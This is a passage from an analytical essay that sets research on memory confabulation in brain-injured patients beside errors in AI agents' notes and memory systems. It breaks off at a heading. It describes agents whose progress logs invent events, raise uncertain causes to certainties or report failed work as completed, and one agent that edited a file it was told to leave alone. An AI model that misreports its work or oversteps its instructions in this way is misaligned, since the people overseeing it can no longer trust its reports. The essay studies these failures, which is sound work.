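The model has so many steps that it could explain almost any error. To test it, researchers have to remove some of the steps and see whether confabulating patients still make errors. Gilboa, Alain and colleagues did this in *Mechanisms of spontaneous confabulations* (2006) with four patients who confabulated after an ACoA aneurysm ruptured. They compared these patients with eight others who had the same kind of rupture but did not confabulate, and with up to 16 healthy people. The comparison with the eight is more important because a ruptured aneurysm alone cannot explain a difference between the two groups.

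After a first experiment on reality filtering, Gilboa and colleagues asked the participants to retell fairy tales and Bible stories. Most people learn such stories in childhood, so the patients had presumably stored them long before they fell ill, and the examiner knows the correct version. A patient who says he went to work yesterday may have moved a real working day to the wrong time. Errors in retelling Snow White can't arise this way, because its events have no date in the patient's own life.

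Only the confabulating patients mixed in other stories or details of their own in significant numbers. For example, a patient telling Snow White might have the wolf from Little Red Riding Hood turn up at the dwarfs' cottage. The memory of the wolf is real, but a healthy person who thought of him while telling Snow White would leave him out. Simple forgetting is enough to explain omissions, such as leaving out the poisoned apple.

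The result counts against the idea that confabulation affects only personal memory, but it still has to be reconciled with the evidence from Korsakoff patients such as C, who confabulated mostly about themselves. A defender of the strategic account can reply that a question such as "What is the capital of France?" requires little search, so few wrong answers come up. On this view, retelling a whole story requires the patient to keep finding the next event, as he must when he describes what he did yesterday. The reply is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the difficulty of the search, which nobody measured directly in these patients.

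Retelling a story doesn't settle the main question, which is whether a patient brings in the wolf because he searched his memory badly, because he failed to reject what he found, or both. The third experiment therefore removed most of the search by giving participants sentences to judge instead of asking them to produce anything themselves. They read sentences, some about their own lives, judged whether each was true or false, and rated their confidence on a two-level scale.

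A sentence describing an event that the patient supposedly took part in cues his memory, so he does not have to work out where to look. If the event is wildly implausible, he can reject it without finding any particular memory. A lifelong bus driver does not have to search his memory to know that he never commanded a submarine. Even so, the confabulating patients accepted implausible events about their own lives, and neither of the other groups did.

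The confabulating patients' confidence also barely tracked their accuracy. Healthy people are usually more likely to be right when they are sure of an answer than when they are unsure, so their confidence is useful to them and to anyone listening. The patients' results are what one would expect if their feeling of rightness no longer depended on the memories it is supposed to assess.

Poor search can explain why a wrong memory comes up, but the third experiment suggests that accepting it is a separate fault. The sentences removed most of the need to search, so the patients should have done much better if poor search were the whole problem. The task surely still involves some search, since a sentence may remind a patient of something similar that he then mistakes for support. But a healthy person with the same reminder would still reject the submarine.

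An earlier case suggests the same thing. Most people find it easier to recognise something than to recall it, because in recognition they are given the item and only have to judge whether they have met it before. *Preserved recall versus impaired recognition* (Delbecq-Derouesné, Beauvois and Shallice, 1990) describes a patient who could still recall things but had impaired recognition. He could evidently still search his memory, but he could not reliably judge whether he had met an item before.

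### What four patients can show

With only four confabulating patients, one unusual case can badly distort an average. The comparison with eight non-confabulating patients helps, but it can't show how common the pattern is among people who confabulate.

The confidence scale is also a weakness because it has only two levels. A patient who is certain of one answer and fairly sure of another may have to give both the same rating. If he chooses the higher level nearly every time, his ratings vary too little to show whether his confidence tracks accuracy. The finding supports the claim that these patients were overconfident, but it is weaker evidence that they had no sense at all of which memories were more accurate.

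Tests of executive function did not distinguish the confabulating patients from the eight other patients with ACoA ruptures. Fotopoulou also mentions findings in which confabulation was not associated with performance on such tests. This supports the strategic account in that a general weakness in planning and reasoning probably doesn't explain the false stories. But it is also a problem for that account, because deliberate evaluation should depend on these same abilities. A person has to hold a memory in mind, think of facts that bear on it and notice a conflict. If the two groups were equally good at that, the difference between them presumably lay in the feeling of rightness. Gilboa and colleagues could also have missed a real difference in executive function because they had so few patients, or the tests may not measure the kind of evaluation that memory requires.

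The result on executive tests seems to contradict the strong link that Nahum and colleagues found between poor mental flexibility and momentary confabulation, but the studies may have measured different things. Nahum and colleagues counted false answers in a group of patients with amnesia, whereas Gilboa and colleagues compared patients who did and did not confabulate after the same illness. Slow, inflexible thinking may make a patient give more false answers without making him a confabulator.

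In *Divided attention during retrieval suppresses false recognition in confabulation*, Ciaramelli, Ghetti and Borsotti (2009) reported that distracting confabulating patients while they tried to recognize items reduced their false recognition. This complicates the idea that patients accept false items because they make too little conscious effort to check them, since distraction should then have increased false recognition. Perhaps a patient who gives the task his full attention retrieves more irrelevant memories and takes them as evidence that he has seen the item before. If so, telling him to think harder could lead to more errors.

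### The Moses illusion

A more direct test of the two checks uses a trick question. Many healthy people say yes when asked whether Moses brought two animals of each kind onto the Ark, although they know it was Noah. The sentence sounds right because Moses is similar enough to Noah. Both are Old Testament figures who deal with God, and water is important in both their stories. Psychologists call this error a semantic illusion.

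*Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (Kan, LaRocque and colleagues, 2010) used the illusion to vary how hard a false statement is to detect. Confabulating patients, non-confabulating patients and a control group were asked to verify a series of statements. Each false statement contained a wrong name or word, which ranged from very close in meaning to the right one to unrelated. Replacing Noah with Moses on the Ark is a close substitution, and replacing him with Napoleon might be an unrelated one. As in the third experiment by Gilboa and colleagues, participants judged statements and did not have to come up with answers, so they had little need to specify cues.

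All three groups accepted wrong words more often when the words were related to the right ones. Both patient groups accepted these related words more often than the control group did, but only the confabulating patients also accepted unrelated words more often.

Kan and colleagues interpret this with a model in which monitoring has two processes, a quick check and a deliberate comparison with what one knows. Napoleon on the Ark feels wrong at once, so a person can reject him without reasoning. Moses resembles Noah so much that he passes the quick check, and rejecting him takes the deliberate comparison. Both groups of patients did badly on that comparison, which several kinds of brain damage may impair. Only the patients who confabulated also accepted Napoleon, which suggests that their quick check had failed too.

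This fits the executive test results, which also suggested that something other than deliberate reasoning separates confabulating patients from the rest. A simpler explanation could be that confabulating patients lean towards saying "yes", which would lead them to accept more false statements of every kind, including absurd ones. They were not agreeing with everything, since the closeness of the wrong word affected them as it affected the others, but a person can prefer "yes" and still be more doubtful about Napoleon than about Moses. The non-confabulating patients also had trouble with the close substitutes but showed no such rise in acceptance of the unrelated ones, which counts against a mere preference for "yes".

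The study also extends the strategic account to general knowledge. Earlier evidence was mostly about patients' own lives. Patients failed to object when an examiner wrongly put Napoleon in a sentence, but the study does not show that they spontaneously invent facts about the world, such as that he built the Ark.

### Where the fast check might take place

Gilboa and Moscovitch's case for the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rests partly on the fact that confabulating patients tend to have damage there. Gilboa, Alain and colleagues (2009) recorded brain activity while patients with damage in this region retrieved old memories, and found that the damage altered the activity at an early stage. This timing offers some further support, because such an early change fits an intuitive check better than slow deliberation.

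It would also fit a region that helps to start retrieval. McCormick and colleagues propose that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex initiates mental imagery, including the scenes that the hippocampus constructs. They compare two studies of patients with damage to the region. In one, patients produced six memories from their lives, then chose a single moment from one of them and described it in as much detail as healthy people did. In the other, patients had to describe whole events lasting minutes or hours, and their accounts were strikingly poor for both recent and distant memories. A failed check does not obviously explain the thin accounts, because patients who accept whatever comes to mind might be expected to say more than other people.

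Both proposals may be true, because a region this large could do more than one thing. The evidence from brain damage is too messy to settle the question. McCormick and colleagues point out that a ruptured aneurysm also tends to cut the region's connections to the hippocampus, and that the metal clip surgeons insert can rule out a later MRI scan. Memory tests also differ. Some interviewers give specific cues whenever a patient gets stuck, which can hide the problem with strategy that a researcher wants to find.

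### Sources and beliefs

The source-monitoring account, which the psychologist Marcia Johnson developed, holds that a memory has no label saying where it came from, so people infer its source from qualities such as how vivid it is and whether it includes sights and sounds. On this account, a confabulating patient makes the inference badly and takes something he imagined, dreamt or heard from someone else for something that happened to him. Dora's rats are an example. The magazine Discover reports an experiment by Turner, Cipolotti and Shallice (2010) that supports the idea. Confabulating patients heard 15 words and silently imagined 15 others from clues such as a fruit beginning with A. Later they remembered the words well but said they had heard many of the imagined ones. But when Johnson, O'Connor and Cantor (1997) tested a confabulating patient, GS, who was poor at identifying sources,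 they found that patients with frontal damage who did not confabulate were also poor at it. GS differed from them in that he had difficulty recalling his own past systematically and tended to imagine events in detail. A source-monitoring deficit may therefore contribute to confabulation, but by itself it doesn't explain why GS confabulated and the others did not.

If the main fault is a failure to reject false ideas, it may affect more than memories. Turner and Coltheart (2010), in *Confabulation and delusion*, suggest that false claims may start in different systems, memory in confabulation and perception or emotion in delusion, but that the same failure of monitoring may let both through. They note that patients with either condition often hold their claims with great conviction, resist contrary evidence and show little concern about what the claims would imply. A shared failure could be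 why it is so hard to tell delusion from confabulation in the woman with the suitcase. It is only a possibility, though, since two different faults could make patients equally stubborn.

### Checking an entry about a backup

Some steps in the model have fairly clear counterparts in an agent that keeps notes. Before filling in the line about the backup test, the agent might decide which files to consult (the plan) and search them for the word "restore" (the cue). Both are visible in the execution record. If the search turned up a successful restore from another customer's project and the agent entered it under Monday, the error would be much like the wolf in Snow White, because in both cases a real item from the wrong story gets through.

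But if the agent wrote the line without opening anything, and nothing in its context window mentioned a restore, it retrieved no record of an event, right or wrong. The strategic retrieval model then does little to explain the entry, because its account of search faults covers errors made while looking for something, and this agent didn't look. The entry alone also can't show whether a language model has an internal signal that resembles the feeling of rightness, since that depends on the language model's workings.

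Henry and the agent are most comparable in how they deliberately evaluate a memory. Henry had to judge his story about his marriage with the same damaged brain that had produced it. An agent with access to the execution record can compare its log entry with a document it did not write. If it doesn't, it resembles Henry only partly, because it could have used an outside check.

The woman in Bern wrongly thought that her little boy needed feeding that morning. A check on whether a remembered event had happened would not have been enough to catch this mistake, because any memory she had of feeding him could have been vivid, plausible and correct in every detail.

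## How the brain separates past from present

The woman in Bern didn't sense that her memory belonged to another time. Most people never have to work out whether a memory belongs to the present. Schnider argues that reality filtering does this for them, so early that they don't notice, and that it has failed in patients who act on their confabulations.

In his account, a person's surroundings or thoughts activate a memory. If the memory does not concern the present, the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex (the rear inner part of the underside of the frontal lobes) signals this within 200 to 300 milliseconds. The person recognises what the memory is about only after around 400 to 600 milliseconds. The signal acts as a filter, and the brain treats any memory that does not trigger it as current.

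A healthy mother who remembers her grown son as a hungry toddler therefore doesn't have to work out that he no longer needs her to feed him. Without the signal, the memory would seem as current as a thought about today's lunch. The feeling of rightness would not help her tell the difference, because a memory can be the right one and still be 30 years out of date.

Schnider adds that the brain stores our thoughts as new memories and records whether they concerned reality. This is how we know the next day that we only thought about taking a trip. Patients whose filter has failed may later remember something they only talked about as something that happened to them. The same fault could then cause both false memories and confusion about the present.

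### A task in which every picture is familiar

The main evidence comes from repeated runs of the kind of picture test that Schnider and colleagues used in 1996. In the first run, people can pick out the repeats by saying "yes" to anything that looks familiar. In the second run, they see the same pictures in a different order, and only repeats within that run count. Every picture now looks familiar, so familiarity no longer identifies the repeats. The first time a violin appears in the second run, the correct answer is "no", even if the person saw it twice an hour earlier.

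Healthy people answer about as fast as in the first run and make few mistakes, even when the runs are only a minute apart. Patients who act on their confabulations do badly even after a break of 30 to 60 minutes.

Researchers summarise the result as a temporal confusion score. A hit is a correct "yes" to a repeated picture, and a false alarm is a "yes" to a picture the person should have rejected.

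Score = (false alarms ÷ hits in run 2) − (false alarms ÷ hits in run 1)

Dividing by hits partly corrects for people who say "yes" more readily. Subtracting the first run removes errors caused by generally poor recognition.

For example, Gilboa and colleagues gave the task to the eight patients in their 2006 study who had had an ACoA rupture but did not confabulate. These patients averaged 34.75 hits and 2.88 false alarms in the first run, then 29.63 hits and 17.00 false alarms in the second. Their score is 17.00/29.63 − 2.88/34.75, or about 0.49, compared with 0.13 for healthy controls. The drop in hits raises the score a little, but it would still be about 0.41 without the drop.

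A high score could mean that the patient barely registers what he is seeing now, so older memories dominate, or that he registers it well enough but can't set the older memories aside. Schnider and Ptak (1999) tried to separate these explanations by giving patients four runs. If the first explanation were right, the patients who acted on confabulations should have missed more repeats than other amnesic patients. They recognised about as many, but their false alarms increased from run to run, which favours the second explanation.

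Recovery provides further evidence. Schnider's group followed eight patients over five years. Seven stopped confabulating, and their performance on the second run returned to normal. The eighth continued to confabulate and to fail the task. Six of the eight remained amnesic, so recovering from confabulation did not depend on regaining a good memory. No other test of memory or executive function followed the course of the disorder as closely. If the brain had simply been healing in general, other test scores should have improved in step with the confabulation too. The sample was small, though, and Schnider's group had also designed the task.

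### A response that is missing

The evidence on timing comes from healthy people who did a similar task while researchers recorded electrical activity from their scalps. In the first run, the activity for new and repeated pictures differed at around 400 to 600 milliseconds after a picture appeared, mainly towards the back of the head. Schnider takes this as the stage at which people recognise a picture. Pictures shown for the first time in the second run, the ones that patients get wrong, differed from the rest much earlier. At 200 to 300 milliseconds, they lacked the negative voltage that every other type of picture produced over the front of the head.

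The filter's signal therefore appears in scalp recordings as a missing response. Schnider's group estimated where the activity came from and concluded that, for these pictures, the brain skips a stage at which large areas of the temporal and parietal lobes are active together. Schnider infers that the filter briefly blocks this joint activity when a memory does not concern the present. This is plausible, but scalp recordings locate brain activity only roughly.

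The brain must already have matched the violin to something in memory before filtering, or it would have nothing to mark as irrelevant. Only conscious recognition of the violin seems to come later. If so, it makes sense that patients feel so certain, because the brain has already treated a memory as current by the time they become aware of it. But the recordings show the process only in healthy people, and Schnider describes the failure in patients, where memories go through unfiltered, as hypothetical.

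### Learning that an expected outcome no longer comes

Schnider believes that reality filtering uses a much older ability called extinction, which is learning that an expected outcome no longer comes. For example, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food will eventually stop pressing it if the food stops coming.

The idea would explain why disappointment does not correct the patients. The retired psychiatrist never found her patients, and the young lawyer never met the judges or colleagues she expected. A healthy person who made such a mistake would surely give up after the first attempt.

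Work on monkeys links extinction to the same part of the brain. When researchers removed the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, monkeys kept choosing an object that no longer brought a reward. Damage elsewhere in the prefrontal lobes did not cause this problem. The area also contains many neurons that fire when an expected reward fails to arrive. Schnider suggests calling them "reality neurons", because he thinks the brain uses the same signal to mark memories that do not concern the present.

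Nahum, Ptak and colleagues (2009) tested the idea in amnesic patients with a reversal-learning task, in which a rule that has worked stops working and the person has to switch. The patients saw two faces and had to predict which one would have a target on its nose. Those who confused reality learned the first rule as well as the other amnesic patients did. But when the target stopped appearing on the face they had learned to choose, they had significantly more trouble switching to the other one. Across all the patients, disorientation was closely related to this difficulty but not to other cognitive measures.

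This is striking because predicting a dot on a nose doesn't require recalling one's own past. But the patient must both give up the old face and choose the new one, and someone who gets stuck in any routine might fail for that reason. The two groups learned the first rule similarly well, though, which counts against a general difficulty with the task.

Timing is also a problem, because the neurons in the monkey experiments respond after a reward has failed to arrive. When the lawyer thinks of her court files, she hasn't started looking for them, so nothing has failed to happen yet. If her brain marks the thought as irrelevant within 300 milliseconds, it has to rely on information it already has, such as how earlier searches ended or the fact that she is in a hospital bed. Schnider doesn't specify what this information is, and one of his open questions is what makes a real memory count as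 current.

Two other findings do suggest a shared mechanism. When healthy people waited for an event that did not occur, the electrical response came at 200 to 300 milliseconds and looked similar to the response in the picture task, even though no reward was at stake. Dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps the brain learn from rewards, also affects reality filtering. Healthy people made more false alarms on a very difficult version of the task when they took L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine, than when they took risperidone, which blocks dopamine.

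### Failing the task without confabulating

The eight patients in the worked example had a score of 0.49 although they did not confabulate. Six of them scored high in this first experiment by Gilboa and colleagues. If a broken reality filter were enough to cause confabulation, most of the eight should have confabulated too. Some of them also did badly on a task with no time element, in which they had to tell pictures they had seen from very similar ones. The patients who confabulated failed both tasks.

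Schnider replies that his own studies compared patients with about equally severe amnesia. He thinks the task may predict confusion poorly when researchers choose patients for having the same illness, regardless of how severe their other problems are. A study he co-wrote on disorientation in Alzheimer's disease was consistent with this.

The severity of amnesia matters because a patient can confuse the two runs only if he remembers something of the first. If he has forgotten it completely, the pictures in the second run seem new to him, and he correctly says "no" to them whether or not his reality filter works. If the eight patients had fairly good memories, they remembered more pictures that they could confuse between runs than severely amnesic patients would have. Their hits in the first run suggest that they could at least recognise pictures over short intervals.

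This can explain only part of the result. Healthy people presumably remember the first run better than any patient does, yet they scored 0.13. Remembering the first run makes mistakes possible, but something else must cause them. Many of the eight probably had a weak filter and still did not confabulate.

Schnider also objects that the two tasks measure different things. When healthy people did both, each task produced a distinctive electrical response in the brain at 200 to 300 milliseconds, but the two responses had opposite polarity. This suggests that the brain uses different processes to separate past from present and to tell a picture from a close lookalike. A patient could fail both tasks because the damage affects both processes, and Schnider accepts that both may contribute to confabulation in some patients.

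The picture task can also miss a patient who confuses past and present. One patient in Schnider's group was so suspicious of the second run that he said "no" to every picture and so made no false alarms. When the researchers repeated the test and told him that both correct "yes" answers and correct rejections would count, he showed the usual confusion. Other patients had such severe amnesia that they retained nothing from the first run, but they still failed the extinction task.

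Both explanations are reasonable, but the retests make the theory somewhat too easy to confirm, because a confabulating patient who passes one test gets another chance to fail. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to retest patients who do not confabulate just as often, and decide in advance which result counts.

According to Schnider, the picture task has reliably separated patients who confuse reality from other amnesic patients, including those whom Nahum and colleagues studied in 2012, but the studies he cites are from his own group. Together with Gilboa's results, they suggest that a failed filter is more likely to contribute to confabulation than to cause it alone. Patients may confabulate only if they also lack the quick check that lets other people reject absurd statements. Schnider limits the account to disoriented patients who act on their confabulations, so it is not meant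 to explain why a patient puts the wolf into Snow White.

### Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex

Fourteen of Schnider's patients confused reality for weeks or months. Their brain lesions overlapped most in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex. In healthy people, repeated runs of a similar picture task also activated this area, whereas the first run activated the area around the hippocampus. Two different methods therefore implicate the same area. The lesion overlap alone would be weaker evidence because, like the review of 79 published cases, it leaves out patients with the same damage who do not confabulate.

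Schnider reports that, excluding patients with dementia or general confusion, every known patient with a limited lesion had damage in this area or in one directly connected with it. Because the orbitofrontal cortex connects with many parts of the brain, this claim could still fit Dalla Barba and La Corte's count of more than 20 lesion sites, but it is also harder to disprove.

Schnider also rejects Dalla Barba's view that patients can confabulate only if at least part of the hippocampus still works. He writes that patients who confuse reality often have no hippocampal damage, but that the damage can also be "maximal", and that even extremely severe amnesia does not protect patients from this confusion. A single patient who confabulated after losing the hippocampus completely on both sides would refute Dalla Barba's claim, but a patient with very extensive damage would not, because some working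 tissue might remain.

*Anatomical and functional predictors of disorientation after first-ever brain damage* (2023) examined a larger group of 84 rehabilitation patients, who were not selected for confabulation. It studied disorientation, which accompanies the kind of confabulation that patients act on. Each patient answered 20 questions about the time, the place, their situation and who they were. Orientation was worse in patients with more temporal confusion (a correlation of −0.71) and better in those who recognised more items (0.67) or recalled more words after a delay (0.63). Executive function did not predict orientation once the researchers accounted for these three measures.

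The result supports Schnider's account but also changes it. He wrote in 2013 that the severity of amnesia was only weakly associated with disorientation, but here ordinary memory predicted disorientation almost as well as temporal confusion did. This makes sense because a person who cannot remember today's date has to guess it even if his filter works.

The researchers could map the lesions of 67 patients, and they looked at how orientation varied with the location of the damage. This avoids the main weakness of overlaying the lesions of confused patients. Disorientation was associated with damage to the right orbitofrontal cortex and to the heads of both caudate nuclei, structures deep in the brain that relay signals from the frontal lobes. The finding fits Schnider's proposed circuit well, but it is less direct evidence about confabulation, because a disoriented patient can simply say that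 he doesn't know where he is.

### A shared network

Lesion network mapping is a way to explain how damage in different places could cause the same symptom. For each patient with the symptom, researchers use scans of healthy people to find which regions tend to be active at the same time as the region that is damaged in the patient. They then look for regions that these results have in common. The patients don't need to have had this kind of scan.

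In *Network Localization of Spontaneous Confabulation*, Bateman and colleagues applied the method to 25 lesion sites from published cases, using scans of 1,000 healthy people. The sites were scattered, but all 25 were connected to the mammillary bodies, small structures that shrink in Korsakoff syndrome. The result could link that syndrome to the disorder that follows a ruptured ACoA aneurysm.

Connection to the mammillary bodies distinguished the lesions that caused confabulation from 32 lesions that caused delusions and 135 that caused various symptoms. Compared with 53 lesions that caused amnesia, the confabulation lesions had stronger connections to the orbitofrontal cortex. Confabulating patients usually have amnesia too, so the mammillary bodies may have more to do with their memory loss. The orbitofrontal connection would then be a better clue to why they confabulate.

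How much this adds depends on the method, lesion network mapping, which van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) severely criticised in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*. They showed that the method reduces to simple arithmetic. Scans of healthy people provide a table, C, in which each row shows how closely one region's activity follows that of every other region. The map for a lesion in one region is that region's row. For a group of patients, researchers add or average the rows for the lesion sites, and both give the same pattern. If M is a table of the lesion sites, the map is the sum of M × C.

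This becomes a problem when the lesions are widely scattered. The more rows researchers add, the closer their total comes to the sum of every row in the table. That sum shows which regions are well connected in healthy people, and it would be the same for any symptom.

Van den Heuvel and colleagues recomputed maps for addiction, migraine, stuttering and a disturbed sense of controlling one's actions, and found correlations of 0.62 to 0.89 between them. They also replaced the lesions used for the sense-of-control map with random locations 1,000 times, and the median correlation with the original map was 0.84. We can learn little about patients from a map that looks much the same when the lesions are random. Across 102 published maps, though, the average correlation was only 0.40 (ignoring sign), so many of them differ.

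Aaron Boes, who helped to develop the method, told The Transmitter (*Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*) that researchers already knew about the problem and addressed it with well-matched comparison groups. Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, two other leading proponents, reanalysed their data and concluded that the maps contain information specific to each disorder. Siddiqi objected that the critics had not tested whether a map differed from the maps for other conditions (Askham, 2026, *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*). Van den Heuvel replied that further tests cannot solve the basic problem, because every map still comes from the same table of healthy connections. Fox conceded that his group had never published clear instructions for these analyses.

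In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suggest that both sides are partly right. They moved each group's lesions to random places 10,000 times, keeping their size and shape, and counted a region only if its connections to the real lesions exceeded what random placement would produce. The map for amnesia still included the hippocampus, but nothing remained of the map for migraine or of maps made from random lesions. Van den Heuvel's criticism therefore appears to be right about some maps, but it does not show that the method can never work.

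Bateman's finding that all 25 sites connect to the mammillary bodies is weak evidence on its own, because it does not show what random lesions would produce. The comparisons with delusions and amnesia are more convincing, since those maps came from the same healthy scans and should have shared most of the bias. The mammillary bodies are also not among the regions that van den Heuvel and colleagues repeatedly found in such maps, such as the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. But the ten conditions in Cui's study did not include confabulation, so Bateman's map still needs that test. The orbitofrontal result is also less certain because, as Schnider points out, this type of scan shows the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex poorly.

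The 2023 lesion study and the monkey experiments are better evidence than Bateman's map that the region helps keep behaviour in line with the present, because they involve actual damage. Schnider's case for the region doesn't depend on the map.

### True entries from the wrong time

An agent can also mistake the past for the present. Suppose it tests a backup on Monday and notes that all the files matched. On Wednesday it changes the database, and on Friday it rereads the note and treats the backup as up to date. The note correctly describes a real event, but the backup is now out of date. This is fairly similar to the case of the woman who remembered feeding her son.

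The cause may be different in agents. Schnider's filter works before a person is aware of the memory, and the patient can't repair the filter by looking at a calendar. An agent could compare the date of the note with the date of the database change, if both are in the notes or the execution record. If it doesn't, the reason could be a missing date. Whether agents keep acting on a false note after its predictions fail is a separate question.

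The execution record can also show whether an agent has moved a real event to the wrong time or invented one. If the agent says it restored the backup on Monday and the record shows a restore the week before, the agent may have moved a real event, as C did with his job. If a complete record shows no restore on any date, the agent had no real restore to move, so a failure to separate past from present cannot explain how the restore got into the notes.

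## How invented events enter an agent's notes

The account of an event goes through several versions before an agent rereads it in its notes, and a false detail can enter at almost any stage. In a made-up example from the company that is moving its customer data, the agent runs a trial copy of the customer table on Tuesday. The execution record shows that the software copied 38,600 of 40,000 customers and skipped the other 1,400. It also contains a warning that the format of their phone numbers may have caused the skips.

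The surrounding software puts this output into the model's context window, perhaps in a shortened form. As newer material fills the window, the software may drop the old output or compact the whole history into a summary. The model no longer sees whatever the summary leaves out (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). By Wednesday, all that remains of the trial copy may be one sentence in a summary. The agent copies that sentence into its progress log, and in a new session on Friday it reads the log and takes the sentence as fact.

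### Four kinds of error

The sentence can go wrong in at least four ways.

| Execution record | Entry in the notes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 38,600 customers copied, 1,400 skipped | "Trial copy finished." | Omission |
| 38,600 customers copied, 1,400 skipped | "Trial copy skipped 14,000 customers." | Distortion |
| Phone number format is a possible cause | "Phone number format caused the skips." | Raised certainty |
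| No message from anyone about the skipped customers | "Support team checked the skipped customers and agreed to leave them out." | Invention |

Leaving out the skipped customers is ordinary forgetting. The wrong number changes a real event, and the firm statement about phone numbers removes a doubt. Only the support team's agreement closely resembles confabulation, because the agent made up a plausible event, as MG did with his friend in the neurology department.

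The boundary isn't sharp, because researchers also count it as confabulation when a patient moves a real event to the wrong time, as C did with his job. But anyone can copy a number or a date wrongly, so when an agent does it, we have little reason to compare the agent with a patient.

### Missing and outdated facts

Researchers have measured omissions more thoroughly than inventions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) examines how compaction drops side constraints, the conditions a user attaches to a task. An agent that has lost one may do something the user explicitly forbade, such as disclosing private information or skipping a required check. In an example from *Slipstream* (2026), an agent had partly verified Tom as the answer to a question and hadn't yet checked two other candidates. The summary listed only the other two as awaiting verification. The agent investigated them and never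 returned to Tom, the right answer.

In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to find the stage at which such errors arise. They tested memory systems, which are programs that pick facts out of conversations and store them for a language model to use later. They invented 20 users and generated about 30,000 rounds of dialogue between these users and an AI assistant. Because they had written the users' lives, they knew which facts a system should store, when a fact changed, and how the system should answer each of 3,467 questions.

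At the first stage, the five systems whose stored entries the researchers could inspect kept between 15% and 74% of the facts they should have kept, and the average accuracy of what they stored was between 32% and 62%. Results for the later stages were available for six systems.

| Stage | Correct | Wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating a stored fact | 5–62% | 0.26–1.15% | 37–94% |
| Answering a question | 35–67% | 15–30% | 18–35% |

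Wrong updates look very rare partly because the systems made so few updates. The published rates imply that between about 0.7% and 10% of the updates they did make were wrong. Chen and colleagues also point out that a low error rate here is not evidence of a reliable system.

Wrong information was nearly as common as missing information in the answers. Some of the wrong information probably appears because the systems lose facts early and the language model later invents replacements. But a system that misses an update can also give an answer that used to be true. For example, the store may still list a user's old job after she becomes a senior researcher. The counts don't separate outdated answers from invented ones, and an outdated answer is more like the suitcase woman's memory of a hungry toddler than like MG's friend.

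The researchers also had the assistant mention false details that the user neither confirmed nor denied. MemOS, the system that stored the most correct facts, ignored only 45% of these false details, and only 29% when the researchers padded the conversations with irrelevant material. In one example, the assistant refers to a user's friends Linda and Mark, the user replies about Linda and Joseph, and the system stores Mark. This is closer to a source-monitoring error than to invention, because the system stored the assistant's mistake as a fact about the user.

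The study has weaknesses. Its users were fictional, and GPT-4o both answered the questions and judged the answers. Several authors work for MemTensor, which makes MemOS, the top-scoring system. More importantly for the comparison with patients, the stored facts were about the users, so a system that gets Barbara's job title wrong has not given a false account of its own past.

It is also unclear how much the lost details matter in practice. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested five compaction methods with four leading models on long programming and research tasks. None consistently did better than letting the model summarise its own history, and saving the full history to a file that the agent could open did not consistently help either. The agents may rarely have needed what they had lost, or they may not have looked for it. These tests score the finished work,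 so an invented entry that did no damage would not have affected the results.

### Notes that get worse with rewriting

Agents often revise their notes instead of only adding to them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that turn past work into general lessons and keep rewriting them as new work comes in. Its clearest experiment used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test of inferring rules from examples of coloured grids. The model GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 without notes.

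The researchers then showed GPT-5.4 the correct solutions one puzzle at a time, and it updated its file of lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the detailed results show that it was the share solved.) When the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it continued to solve every puzzle, even after 50 rounds. Both files came from the same correct solutions, so the difference must come from how the model wrote and revised them.

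In a larger experiment, rewriting existing lessons reduced accuracy the most. After 400 steps, a model that rewrote its lessons had an accuracy of 43.2%, compared with 64.0% for one that could add and delete lessons but not edit them. A model that could only add lessons reached 50.0% if it saw the old ones while writing and 70.0% if it did not. Accuracy was highest, at 76.6%, when the model kept the original worked examples and wrote no lessons.

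More capable models didn't avoid the decline. Zhang and colleagues also gave coding agents full control over their own notes. With GPT-5.5, accuracy was 78% without notes, rose to 80% and fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 gained more at first, from 40% to 58%, but then dropped to 48%.

These are distortions and lost details, not invented events. A lesson that was right for one type of puzzle would lose the condition that limited it to that type, and the agent would then apply it to other types. This loosely resembles Dalla Barba's patients, who mistook a habit for what happened on a particular evening, but nothing in this study required the agents to reconstruct a particular event from a general lesson.

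Rewriting can also distort an instruction, as *Slipstream* shows with a programming task. The agent had finished editing one file and was supposed to leave a second alone. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove a function everywhere, so the agent removed it from both files and the program broke.

### Doubts that disappear

A summary can keep the content of a remark but leave out how uncertain it was. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested this with mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a language model to turn conversations into stored facts. For example, a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion became a plain statement that Alice had administrator clearance. Both products turned all ten planted remarks into firm assertions, while a third system, which stored the original wording, did this with none of them.

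The test used ten remarks that one researcher wrote for it, so it can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The same language model did the extraction for both products, so their identical scores may reflect that model more than memory products in general. The contrast with the verbatim store still shows that the doubt disappeared when the model rewrote the remarks.

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) reports a case from real work in July 2026. Its author was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run a script that sent a series of queries to an outside service. The first two queries returned results on the screen, but the script ran too long and the system stopped it before it could save anything. The compaction summary listed both queries as completed, with their results, and a later session accepted them. When the author opened the output file, he or she found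 11 failed attempts and no successes.

The paper calls the results fabricated, but it also reports that they had appeared on the screen. The summary wrongly presented them as final, which is a case of raised certainty. If the script never saved its results, the 11 failures in the file presumably came from another run. The paper's three other cases, such as an agent that reported a database as working when it had silently failed for 20 days, are mostly failures to check something. All of them come from one person's work over two days.

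Raised certainty only partly resembles the overconfidence of the patients whom Gilboa and colleagues studied. Those patients said how sure they were of their own memories. But an entry without the word "possibly" doesn't show that the model was sure, because the model might have dropped the word to shorten the entry.

### Entries without an event

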